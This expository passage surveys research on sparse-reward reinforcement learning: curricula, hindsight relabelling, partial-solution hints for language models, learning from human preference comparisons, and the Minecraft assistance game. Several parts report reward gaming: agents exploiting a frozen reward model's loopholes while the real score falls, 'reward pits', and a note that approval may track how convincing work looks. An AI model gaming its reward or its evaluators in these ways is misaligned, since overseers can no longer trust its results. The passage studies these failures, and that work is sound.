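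Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, linked the benefit to the learner's limitations. They placed a simulated bird in a grid with three corridors and a worm at the end of one. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible, and the alternative reward added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently.

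When the bird could see the worm and plan at least eight moves ahead, it could find the best route from anywhere, and the extra reward didn't help. The extra reward helped a lot when the bird could plan only a few moves ahead, sometimes as much as being able to plan two more moves would have.

In another version, the bird had no limit on how far ahead it could plan, but it saw the worm only when they were on the same square and could not remember where it had already looked. When rewarded only for eating, it found about 0.1 worms per 10,000 steps, compared with 60 for moving at random. It found 745 with the best alternative reward, which put most of the weight on trying actions the bird had not taken recently and much less on eating. An agent that used the designer's goal but could keep track of where it had looked found 1,153.

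Unlike potential-based shaping, this extra reward never cancels out. The bird needs the reward as long as it can't remember where it has been, and would lose its reason to keep searching if the reward were removed at the end of training. The best training reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the goal, and a more capable learner might need a different one.

Finding such a reward takes a lot of simulation. Sorg and colleagues, like Singh and colleagues, judged each candidate by simulating an agent for thousands of steps and counting how often it ate. This is easy when a program can measure the designer's goal, but it would be much harder if a person had to judge each simulated lifetime.

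## Experiments with easier tasks and demonstrations

A *curriculum* is an arrangement of training tasks, usually from easy to hard. It changes where the learner starts or what it has to do, whereas a shaped reward changes what earns the learner a reward. With a curriculum, finishing the task still earns 1 and failing still earns 0, but the learner gets its first successes on tasks it has some chance of finishing.

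### Curricula in simulated worlds

One way to make a task easier is to start the learner next to the goal, as in the combination lock. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces this idea to robot experiments by Asada and colleagues in the 1990s, under the name "learning from easy missions". *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) showed how to choose the starting points automatically. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to slide a ring down a tight-fitting peg, and it received a reward only when the ring was close to the bottom. A reward for reducing the distance to the bottom would not have worked, because the arm would have learned to put the ring down beside the peg.

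The method needs one example of the finished state, with the ring in place. The arm makes short series of random movements from there, and the positions it reaches become candidate starting points. The trainer keeps those from which the current policy succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, then repeats the process from them. In that range, the variance of a reward of 0 or 1 is at least 0.09, and the maximum possible is 0.25. The trainer also mixes in some older starting points so that the policy keeps succeeding from them.

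With ordinary training from positions all around the peg, the arm succeeded about 10% of the time, and about 2% on a harder task with a key and a lock. It succeeded only from starts very close to the goal, such as when the ring was already on the peg. With the reverse curriculum, the same learning algorithm succeeded from a wide range of distant starts. But the method works only if the trainer can put the arm in any position and the task is reversible, so that random movements can lead away from the goal and back.

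*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) makes easier tasks out of failed attempts. The policy receives the goal as part of its input. When an attempt misses the goal, the trainer stores a second copy of the attempt and replaces the goal with whatever the attempt did reach, so the copy counts as a success. In the paper's simplest test, the learner flips one bit at a time in a row of bits and gets −1 per step until the row matches a target pattern. A row of 40 bits has about a trillion possible patterns. An exploration bonus doesn't help, because the learner already sees new patterns all the time but never reaches the target. DQN, a standard algorithm, solved rows of up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 bits with relabelled goals.

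Relabelling only provides goals that the learner can reach by accident. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the goal's distance, so a learner may only ever fail at the real task. Andrychowicz and colleagues ran into this problem with a robot arm that had to lift a box to a point in the air. At first they could train it only by starting half the attempts with the box already in the gripper. They later found that putting the target on the table in some attempts was enough, which also mixes in an easier task.

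A third approach is to have a program choose the tasks. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) calls this program the teacher. The teacher tracks how quickly the learner's score on each task is changing and favours the tasks with the fastest change in either direction, since a falling score means the learner is forgetting. The score on the final task can't guide these choices because it may stay at zero for a long time whatever the teacher chooses. The researchers tested the method on a Minecraft maze of four rooms separated by walls and lava. An agent that trained only on the full maze made no progress, and one that trained on an even mixture of five difficulty levels learned slowly. The teacher did about as well as a schedule the researchers had tuned by hand.

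Teachers of this kind can waste a lot of training. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes one that at first spent 66% of the time on tasks the agent could not learn yet, and later spent 90% on tasks the agent had already learned. Matiisen and colleagues also assume that the final task contains the elements of the easier ones. In language models, whether a curriculum works at all can depend on whether that assumption holds.

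### Four methods that could not start

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, by Jatin Prakash and Anirudh Buvanesh, uses a graph puzzle that is a good test because its difficulty is easy to adjust. The model reads a list of connections between the numbered points of a star-shaped graph and has to write the path from the centre to a target point at the end of one branch. It can solve this by following one branch to its end, returning to the centre if the target isn't there, and trying the next. The reward is 1 for the right path and 0 for anything else. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, never earned a reward on graphs with ten branches of ten points.

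The first of the four methods was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards. It sampled five answers to each puzzle, and since all five were wrong, every advantage was zero.

The second, VinePPO, gives separate credit to each step of an answer. The model finishes the answer three times from just before the step and three times from just after it, and the credit is the change in the success rate. This credit comes entirely from the reward for the final answer, so it was zero on this puzzle, where the success rate was zero both before and after the step.

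In the third method, progress rewards, a different model called the *prover* finishes the answers. The usual prover, the starting model with four tries, also failed every time, so Prakash and Buvanesh trained two better provers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the large puzzles. The signal was then no longer flat, since between half and three-fifths of the steps received some credit, but the model still solved nothing and often ended up repeating the same characters or words. They suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained. A step that helps a prover can be useless to a model that doesn't know how to continue from it.

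The last method trains the model to get at least one of several answers right, in the hope that its answers will become more varied. Its formula multiplies the updates by weights that become very large when the model almost always fails. These weights pushed the model strongly away from wrong answers, and it again began to repeat characters. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented this, but the model then learned nothing.

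### Which easy puzzles helped

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to the first method and changed only the puzzles. They made half of them smaller, with five branches of five points, and the model learned to solve the large ones. Other small puzzles did not have this effect.

| Smaller puzzles in the mixture | How the model solved them | Learned the large puzzle? |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of five points | Probably by searching one branch after another | Yes |
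| Two branches of five points | Often checked two branches, then answered | No |
| Five branches of two points | Looked up the target in the list | No |
| Equal parts of all three | – | Yes |

In the two mixtures that failed, the average reward levelled off at around 0.5, which a model gets by solving all the small puzzles and none of the large ones. When each branch has only two points, including the centre, the target is directly connected to the centre, so the model never needs to follow a path or go back.

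The failure with two branches is a little harder to explain. A model that correctly checks two of ten branches should find the target and earn the reward on about one in five large puzzles, which would bring the average to about 0.6. The model probably also made mistakes on the longer branches.

The prover that solved about 65% of the large puzzles had trained only on smaller ones, graphs with five branches of five points. So once a model has learned the medium-sized puzzle, its rewards on the large one already vary a lot, and ordinary training can teach it to solve the large one. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the smaller puzzles teach skills, such as following a branch without inventing connections, so the model can search among a few useful procedures instead of all possible strings of words.

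Because the mixture of all the sizes worked, the paper recommends including every available level of difficulty instead of trying to guess the right one. The experiment covered one puzzle and one model, and the method still requires a model that can solve some of the easy examples at the start.

### When easy problems get in the way

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about maths problems. They selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a somewhat larger open model, had failed to solve in 128 attempts. When they retested it on their set of 256 problems, it got 0.6% of its answers right, so the problems were extremely hard for it but not all impossible.

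They first tried to make the model explore more. An entropy bonus made the model's choice of words more and more random without making more problems solvable. GRPO normally limits how much one update can raise the probability of a word. They raised this limit so that the model could learn more from a rare success, with much the same result. They also rewarded the model for solving a problem at least once in *k* attempts, but this worked worse as *k* increased.

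Next they added easy problems, which the model could already solve about 30% of the time. The table shows the percentage of answers to the hard problems that were correct after training. The last column shows the results with hints, the method they eventually developed.

| Problems used in training | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 15.5 |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 14.3 |
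| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 14.0 |

Without hints, every addition of easy problems made the model worse at the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, which Schaul and colleagues found in small problems where different situations shared weights. The policy gets most of its reward from problems it can already solve, so most of the training signal comes from them, and the resulting changes to the shared weights can hold back progress on the others.

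Dilution may explain some of the decline, because hard problems made up only about a fifth of the training set when 1,000 easy ones were included. Adding a hinted copy of each hard problem raised that share only to about a third, but the success rate rose from 2.2% to 14.0%, which seems too large an increase for reduced dilution alone to explain.

The model also kept more ability than you would guess from the 2.2%. It solved 25% of the hard problems when given 16 attempts at each, about the same as the model that had trained with only 256 easy problems. On AIME 2025, a competition with more moderate problems, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 50% after training on hard problems alone. A trainer who cares mostly about ordinary problems might be happy with that tradeoff.

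To isolate the interference, Qu and colleagues trained a model on one hard problem paired with one easy problem at a time. They compared two easy problems that the model initially solved about equally often. One was similar to the hard problem, based on a numerical comparison of their texts, and the other was very different. The unrelated problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one. According to the main text, the related problem slightly sped up learning, but according to a caption, learning was slower than with the hard problem alone. Both accounts have the related problem interfering much less than the unrelated one.

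### Part of a solution as a hint

POPE shows the model the beginning of a human-written solution. For each hard problem, the trainer tries beginnings of several lengths and picks the shortest one from which the starting model gets the right answer at least once. If none works, the trainer picks a random beginning shorter than a quarter of the full solution. The trainer then prompts the model to study the partial solution and continue from it. Each hard problem appears in the training set twice, once with the partial solution and once without, and the model gets the usual reward for a correct final answer.

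Giving the model a hint, as POPE does, resembles starting a robot near its goal. It also resembles the method of Amani and colleagues, who reveal less of the solution as the model improves, though POPE keeps the hint the same throughout. It is less obvious why training with a hint should help the model when there is no hint, since the model never trains to write the hint itself.

According to Qu and colleagues, training with the hint teaches the model how to finish the problem from a promising point, so without the hint it only has to reach a similar point. This is easier for language models that reason at length, because they often restate earlier steps, check them and go back. When a model does this after reading a hint, it practises lines of reasoning that are closer to the original problem and that it might also reach without the hint.

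They tested this explanation by changing the prompt to forbid the model from repeating or referring to any part of the hint. The model then solved more problems with hints and fewer without them. This fits their explanation fairly well, since the new prompt made the hinted problems easier to learn but removed the overlap between hinted and unhinted answers.

When the model trained on hard problems alone, hints raised the share of hard problems it could solve within 16 attempts from 33% to 43%, but raised single-attempt accuracy by only two points. The larger benefit was that hints helped protect the model from the harm of training on easy problems, as the table shows. Hints also helped on new problems. On HMMT 2025, a harder competition than AIME, the model that trained with 1,000 easy problems got 40% right when its training included hints and 37% when it didn't.

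Qu and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate the complete solutions. In the proofs for simple policies, supervised learning avoids the slow start of learning from rewards, but here the model got only 2.0% of its answers to the hard problems right, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48% before training to 34%. Human solutions look very different from the long reasoning the model had learned to write, and copying them disrupted that reasoning. Training the model on the hints followed by its own successful continuations did less harm, but it still got only 5.1% of its answers to the hard problems right. The solutions were far more useful as starting points than as text to copy. Qu and colleagues expect hints to be less effective when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires.

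### Why the two experiments disagree

Training on hard examples alone left the graph model at zero, so adding easy puzzles could not make it worse. In the maths experiment, however, training on the hard problems alone raised accuracy from 0.6% to 13.6%, so adding easy problems could reduce that gain.

The graph tasks also had more in common with each other than the maths problems did. The same search procedure solves a star with five branches and a star with ten, whereas two maths problems may need different ideas. The experiment with two maths problems supports this explanation. The graph mixtures that failed also support it, because the model could solve their small puzzles without learning to search.

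The size of the gap between easy and hard problems may also matter. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, studied a one-layer Transformer that can already perform each step of a calculation and must learn to chain the steps together, with a reward only for the final answer. Beyond a certain number of steps, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small. If the training set contains problems of many lengths, the short ones become learnable first, and improvement on them makes slightly longer ones learnable. Progress is steady when each length is a modest multiple of the one before, but when the jumps are large, the success rate stays flat for a long time and then rises suddenly. They saw a similar pattern when they trained language models on multiplication problems with different mixtures of lengths.

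This theory loosely fits the two experiments. The graph puzzles went from branches of five points to branches of ten, while the maths problems went from a 30% success rate to almost none, with nothing in between. But all the problems in the theory require the same skill, so it cannot explain why graphs with two branches of five points failed while graphs with five branches of the same length worked.

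Sudden jumps also make it hard to know when a method has failed. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on coding problems that it initially never solved. The model was first rewarded for the share of tests its program passed, and then only for passing all of them. For about 450 steps of the second phase, it solved fewer than 1% of the problems, but then its success rate rose abruptly and eventually approached 100%. The first phase worked because failed programs differed in how many tests they passed, unlike those in Li and Shi's software repair experiment.

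Other studies support each side in part. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that training on a full set of problems mostly improved results on those that were already easy. Training only on hard problems increased the number of problems a model could solve within 128 attempts, while training only on easy ones reduced it. But long training on the hard problems made the model forget how to solve some easy ones. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), questions of medium difficulty prepared a model for hard ones better than easy questions did. *Learning from Less* (2026) found that models trained only on easy counting questions failed on harder ones, and that training on a mixture of difficulties prevented this. But on its graph problems, neither kind of training got models past the easy level, partly because they ran out of space to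 write their answers.

Neither "include everything" nor "leave out the easy problems" therefore seems wise as a general rule. The trainer would learn more from a small trial that measures the success rate at each level of difficulty separately, because an average can hide the differences between levels, as the graph model's reward of 0.5 did.

### A video model with almost no successes

The same dependence on the starting success rate appears in models that produce video. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. In Maze, the video must show a path from start to finish. In FlowFree, it must connect pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill a grid without overlapping. They first trained the model on videos of correct solutions, then used a form of GRPO with groups of 16 videos.

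When a correct solution earned 1 and everything else earned 0, the success rate changed as follows.

| Training steps | Maze (%) | FlowFree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 67.2 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 68.9 | 2.5 |
| 600 | 70.1 | 2.4 |
| 800 | 71.5 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 72.9 | 2.5 |

Zhu and colleagues call this a cold-start problem. The problem is about as severe as the one-weight policy would suggest. In that example, a success rate of 66.1% grows about 90 times as fast as one of 2.4%, or about 30 times as fast if the algorithm divides by the spread of the rewards, as GRPO does. Maze gained 6.8 points, so FlowFree should have gained less than a quarter of a point, too little to detect in a test of 1,000 puzzles. The comparison is only rough because a real network has many weights and the puzzles vary in difficulty.

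Doubling the supervised training on solution videos barely helped, raising the success rate on FlowFree from 2.4% to 2.5%. Zhu and colleagues raised it to 7.9% by giving partial credit, for example for connected paths and for covering more of the grid. Maze didn't need partial credit, and the model reached 72.2% there with partial credit.

Like other shaped rewards, partial credit can reward a model that makes no progress on the task. In FlowFree, 35% of the partial credit was for keeping the original dots in place, so a video in which nothing happened would have earned at least that much. But the model could earn more by drawing paths, and it learned to do so.

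### What would an easy version of an alignment goal be?

In these experiments, an easier task helped if the learner's attempts at it already received different rewards and if the learner could apply what it learned to the harder task. It is simple to make a smaller graph or start a robot closer to a peg, but it's much less clear how to make an easier version of helping someone, avoiding harm or accepting correction.

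*Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) describes a method in which a language model writes its own practice problems. The method's prompt suggests three kinds of easier problem: a special case, a version with fewer conditions, and a part of the problem whose answer would help solve the whole. Each may have a counterpart in alignment.

For the Minecraft assistant, a special case could be a house that the human has almost finished, or a very small house, much as small gridworlds can prepare agents for larger ones in shutdown training. The assistant would guess correctly more often, so its reward would depend less on luck. But it could fill the last gap in a wall by continuing the pattern, without learning how people reveal what they want. It might then be no better prepared for an empty building site than the graph model was for a large star after learning to look up its target in a list.

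Training could start with fewer conditions, such as a single rule, and add others later. But if the only signal is a penalty for breaking rules, the agent can still avoid it by doing nothing. An agent that learns to stay still under one rule will also satisfy every other rule of that kind, so the behavior transfers perfectly but remains useless.

Working out which house the human wants before building anything might be a useful part of the assistant's problem to train on. The trainer could reward correct guesses if the human's plan is available during training. Experimenters would have to check that better guesses lead to better help, because the assistant also has to learn when to act on a guess that may be wrong.

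Failures could also be relabelled as successes under a different plan, since a house that is wrong for one person may be exactly what another would want. But training on many relabelled records might teach the assistant to ignore the person. The relabelling method of Andrychowicz and colleagues relies on the goal having no effect on how the environment responds to the learner's actions. Here the human is part of the environment, and what the human does depends on the plan. If the trainer changed the plan afterwards, the record would show a person working towards one house while the reward was for another.

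A trainer could instead give a hint by showing the assistant part of the plan in some attempts. POPE's experiment with the changed prompt suggests a danger, because the model got better at using hints but improved less without them. An assistant that can read the plan has little need to learn from the human's behaviour.

A program can check a path through a large graph as reliably as a path through a small one, but a person who easily recognises good advice about a simple choice may be unable to tell whether a long technical plan is sound. As a curriculum moves from simple advice to technical plans, human approval that at first depended mostly on the quality of the work may therefore come to depend more on how convincing the work looks.

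## Experiments with human judgement or a hidden human goal as the only reward

Curricula and demonstrations need someone who knows the task well enough to break it into parts or perform it. A person who can do neither may still recognise which of two attempts is better. Since 2017, researchers have tested how much a network that starts with random weights can learn from this kind of judgement.

### Robots that learned from comparisons

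Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players that never saw a task reward. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called it a tie or declined to compare them. A reward model, which they call the reward predictor, learned from these choices to score each moment. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

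P = e^(R₁)/(e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

Two clips with equal total scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being the one a person prefers. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The agent trained on the predictor's scores with an ordinary policy-gradient method, while the person compared new clips of its behaviour. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

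The researchers also removed other hints about the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens and didn't let the agent know when it had lost a life or a game had ended, because even the end of a game can reveal that something went wrong.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons learned nearly as much as agents trained on the true reward. Nobody had written a reward function for a backflip, but a one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

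These results show that human judgement can sometimes build skill from nothing. They probably depended on how much the earliest clips differed. A quarter of the comparisons used clips from a policy with random weights, and for Hopper, people were instructed to prefer the robot that moved further to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. A robot that twitches at random drifts right in some clips and left in others, so people could rank its attempts long before any of them was good. They were also instructed to rank standing still below moving right, so doing nothing was never the best solution.

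The signal also rewarded competence, though, because the instructions described a task. The robots learned to run because people preferred running. Someone who compared clips only for harmlessness would have had no particular reason to reward speed or balance.

Training on a learned reward sometimes worked slightly better than training on the true one, as it did on the robot tasks when a program made 1,400 comparisons using the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward acts as a kind of shaped reward because it assigns value to behaviour that usually comes before a reward. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons worked much better than the program's, apparently because people were instructed to prefer robots standing upright.

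### Mixed results in Atari games

Seven Atari games were harder. When a program supplied the preferences by always choosing the clip with more points, the agents came close to matching ordinary training on *BeamRider* and *Pong*. They also came close on *Seaquest* and *Q\*bert*, but learned more slowly. On *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, they improved a lot but didn't catch up.

In most games, the agent learned about as much from 5,500 human comparisons as from the same number made by the program, or slightly less. The agent that learned *Q\*bert* from people never finished the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

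In *Enduro*, by contrast, the agent trained on people's comparisons did better than the one trained on the game's score. Players score by overtaking other cars, which an agent that drives at random seldom manages. Training on the score therefore worked badly, as did training on the program's comparisons. People, however, tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking.

Part of the difficulty with *Enduro* came from the learning algorithm, so a signal that fails with one algorithm may still work with another. In later experiments with simulated judges, DQN scored about 1,600 on the game, while the earlier policy-gradient agent had scored 0.

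The timing of the comparisons mattered too. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the predictor learned only part of the goal, because the comparisons didn't include the situations that a better player gets into. One *Pong* agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

### Games in which points are rare

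Rewards are rarer in *Montezuma's Revenge* than in any of those seven games. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added it and two others that need a lot of exploration, *Hero* and *Private Eye*, to six of the earlier games. The paper compared agents that learned from preferences alone with agents that also started from a few expert demonstrations. A program made most of the preference judgements, up to 6,800 per run.

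On *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents trained only on preferences made no progress. On *Hero*, extra preference comparisons didn't help unless the agent also had demonstrations.

A rough calculation shows why. If random play finds the key in *Montezuma's Revenge* about once in 300,000 steps, about one in 12,000 25-step clips will show it. The full budget of 6,800 comparisons covers 13,600 clips, so the judge would expect to see the key about once. Nearly every other pair is a tie because neither clip scores any points, and a predictor that learns from ties gives every clip the same score. The program also penalized the end of a game. Early in training, that penalty may have been the main difference between clips, and it favours caution over exploration.

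Demonstrations made a large difference. Just a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, improved performance significantly. In the best version, the program also automatically preferred clips of the expert to clips of the beginner. That agent averaged about 3,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 4,640 for an agent with the same demonstrations and the real score, and 33,220 for the expert.

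Demonstrations did not always help the agent. The *Enduro* expert played rather badly, and agents did better without the demonstrations. On *Private Eye*, adding preferences to imitation seriously harmed performance, except when the program also labelled the expert's clips as better.

### When people try to guide exploration

A person can see that an agent is heading towards the key and encourage it, which might give human feedback an advantage over a program's. The people in the experiment did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, although they were told to judge only the outcome they saw. This led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent kept repeating the behaviour that people had liked without making progress.

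This resembles the cyclist that rode in circles to collect its reward for approaching the goal. When a person prefers a step to the left, they mean that the agent should go left and then carry on, but the predictor may learn only that being on the left is good. Even if each comparison is sensible, the reward that fits all of them can be highest in the wrong place.

People also marked down clips in which the character in *Montezuma's Revenge* died, although the game takes no points away for a death. The agent became passive, which is another do-nothing solution. People mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, which hardly mattered in most games but did significant damage in this one.

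A person can correct some of these problems by continuing to watch. To test this, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from the beginning. On *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agent found loopholes that raised its predicted reward while its real score fell. When comparisons continued during training, the judge could mark down a loophole as soon as the agent started to use it. The successful agents had learned from a reward that kept changing as they did, and training on its final version alone sometimes worked less well.

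### Exploring before the first question

Demonstrations solve the problem of uninformative clips, but they can be hard to obtain. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead lets the agent explore before it asks for any judgements. A policy with random weights reaches few situations and does nothing coherent in them, so a judge learns very little from its clips. Kong and Yang's theory also has the agent explore first and ask later.

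In the first phase, the agent gets a novelty bonus for each state s:

r(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖,

where s_k is the k-th nearest of the states the agent has already visited. A state far from the others earns more than one in a crowd, so the agent spreads out. For a robot, a state is a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, which makes distance easier to interpret than it would be for a screen full of pixels.

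The whole algorithm works as follows:

1. Explore using only the novelty bonus.
2. Ask a judge to compare pairs of clips, and train the reward model on the answers.
3. Use the new reward model to rescore everything the agent has done so far.
4. Train the policy on both old and new experience, then return to step 2.

The third step lets the agent keep learning from old attempts after the reward model changes. Without it, the agent's records would contain scores from several versions of the reward.

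With 1,400 comparisons made by a program, this method did as well as training on the true reward on three simulated walking and running tasks. Even with 2,100 comparisons, the older method of Christiano and colleagues, rebuilt with a newer learning algorithm, did worse than the same algorithm trained on the true reward.

To measure what exploration contributed, Lee and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with and without the first phase. The robot that explored first learned faster and ended up walking better. Adding the same phase to the older method improved its results on two of the three tasks, so the benefit didn't depend on the rest of PEBBLE.

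They credit this to more varied clips, which should produce a better reward model. But a robot that has explored has also practised moving its legs, and PEBBLE keeps learning from those early records. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more varied clips from the effect of that practice.

PEBBLE also taught Hopper to do a backflip, with only 50 human comparisons instead of 900. The two experiments differed in several ways, so the reduction can't be attributed to exploration alone. For the hardest robot-arm tasks, the researchers allowed up to 50,000 comparisons. At four seconds each, these would take a person about 55 hours, which is presumably one reason to use a program instead.

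### Clips that a judge can't tell apart

Exploration makes clips more varied, but two clips of different movements can still be equally good or bad. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare clips of simulated robots and checked the answers against the true reward. The closer two clips were in quality, the more often people chose the wrong one.

A common way to choose questions makes this worse. Many methods train several reward models and ask people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagree most. Suppose each model's estimate of the difference between two clips is off by about 1. If the true difference is 5, the models predict a preference for the better clip with probabilities between about 98% and 99.8%, so they hardly disagree. If the true difference is 0, their predictions range from about 27% to 73%. Mu and colleagues prove, under simple assumptions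 about these errors, that choosing by disagreement favours pairs of nearly equal quality, which are the hardest for people to judge.

To fix this, they teach the agent a set of distinct skills before collecting any judgements, then favour pairs of attempts from skills with different estimated rewards. In their tests, a simulated judge chose at random when two attempts were too close to tell apart. The share of pairs it could tell apart rose from 33% to 48% for a running cheetah, but only from 36% to 38% for a walking four-legged robot.

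Close pairs may be less of a problem if the judge can say that they are close. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated judges with various human weaknesses. On the four-legged robot, a judge that could call a tie or skip a question taught the agent more than one that always had to pick a winner and always picked correctly. Choosing pairs by disagreement produced more ties there, but also better results. A tie correctly teaches the reward model to give two clips similar scores, while a wrong answer moves its scores in the wrong direction.

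That reasoning fails when the judge answers "tie" every time. Ties can help refine a reward model that has other information to work with, but ties alone give the agent nothing to pursue. The agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* had reached this limit. The robot tasks in *B-Pref* avoid it by design, using underlying rewards that are *dense*, meaning that they change at almost every step, because rare rewards would have made exploration a separate difficulty. PEBBLE and S-EPOA were tested on many of the same tasks, so those tests also provide little evidence about what happens when nearly every attempt looks equally bad.

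### A goal that only the human knows

In all these experiments, the goal stayed the same throughout training, but an agent that helps people has to work out a new goal each time. An *assistance game* models this as a two-player game in which a human and an assistant receive the same reward. The reward depends on information θ, such as the plan of a house, that only the human can see. The assistant's policy can use the history of both players' actions, but not θ.

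Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this suits alignment better than training on approval. An assistant can't increase its reward by fooling the human, because the reward depends on the human's real goal. The assistant also has a reason to watch the human closely or ask questions, since learning the goal lets it help more.

The Minecraft assistance game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20. Its world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each empty or holding one of nine types of block, and the goal is one of a collection of houses that people had built. The assistant has over 20,000 possible actions, though only a small share are valid at any moment.

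The reward comes from the *edit distance* d(s, θ), the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current world s into the house θ. An action that changes the world from s to s′ earns

d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

If the house takes 200 actions to build at first and 140 remain at the end, the players have earned 60 points between them. The reward is very dense, because players can earn points without finishing the house and almost every building action changes the score immediately.

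Agents also learn very well from the reward when the goal is visible. Laidlaw and colleagues used PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, to train an agent that could see the plan and built the house alone. It finished 96% of it in five minutes and practically all of it in ten. Human players finished 42% and 80% in the same times.

### Why the assistant stopped building

When the plan was hidden, PPO produced the assistant that built nothing. The researchers then made three cumulative changes. The table shows the results over 1,000 games with houses that were not used in training.

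| Assistant | Share of house built by assistant | Share finished by both players | Human's building actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with memory | 0.0% | 71.6% | 203 |
| Memory removed | 2.2% | 72.4% | 200 |
| Reward only for its own actions | 3.5% | 74.0% | 200 |
| Extra loss for placing the right blocks | 7.2% | 74.1% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 79.8% | 158 |
| No assistant | – | 70.8% | 200 |

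The average reward for acting explains much of the inaction. If a building action is right with probability p and otherwise wrong, its average reward is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is negative when the assistant is right less than half the time. A beginner that is right one time in ten loses an average of 0.8 points per action, so it can immediately do better by stopping.

A more skilled assistant would get more reward by building, but noise in the reward, much of it from the human's actions, makes small improvements in skill hard for PPO to detect.

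Each of the three changes made the problem easier in some way. The first removed the recurrent part of the network, which carries information from one step to the next. Even without it, the assistant could see the half-built house and which player had last changed each block. The second removed the noise from the human's rewards but also changed the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant with this reward may have an incentive to stop the human from building, so that it can place the blocks itself.

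The third change was an auxiliary loss that compared the type of each block the assistant placed with the type in the plan. The ordinary reward gave nothing for a block of the wrong type in the right place, but this loss indicated which type would have been correct. It faded to zero over the first two million steps of training.

They also tried training the network to predict the whole plan. Auxiliary predictions had helped UNREAL, but adding this one to the best PPO assistant reduced the share of the house that the assistant built from 7.2% to 2.8%. The network could learn to predict the plan without learning how to act on the prediction.

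### Predicting the goal, then planning

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules and the conditions for winning. The Minecraft assistant isn't given the human's next actions or the correct blocks, so its network learns to predict both. AssistanceZero uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

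The network has four outputs: probabilities for the assistant's actions (the policy), an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the block at each position in the finished house, and a prediction of the human's next action. To choose an action, the program simulates many continuations. For each one, it picks an action for the assistant, samples a likely human response, and estimates the reward from the predicted house. The policy is then trained to imitate the search's choices.

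Suppose the network predicts a 70% chance that a position should hold stone and a 30% chance that it should be empty. The search gives placing stone there a value of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. PPO would instead receive +1 or −1, mixed with the rewards from later actions, and would need many similar attempts to learn that placing stone there is worthwhile on average.

The separation can also help the assistant escape the do-nothing trap. During training, the program compares the predicted plan with the real one at all 1,100 positions, whether or not the assistant has touched them. An idle assistant can therefore keep learning what people's houses look like and how to predict the rest of a house from a person's early actions. Once its predictions are good enough, the search starts to select building actions.

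Further tests support parts of this explanation. Memory, which hadn't helped PPO, was essential here. In a smaller test, removing it cut the assistant's share of the house from 25.2% to −0.6%, meaning the assistant undid slightly more than it built. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the search mattered for training, but the final policy could act without it.

AssistanceZero got more information than the reward alone because it also trained on the plans. This can't fully explain its success, since PPO with the plan-prediction loss had the same information and failed. But AssistanceZero also differs from PPO in other ways, such as reusing older experience, and no experiment isolates the benefit of separating prediction from planning.

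### Helping real people

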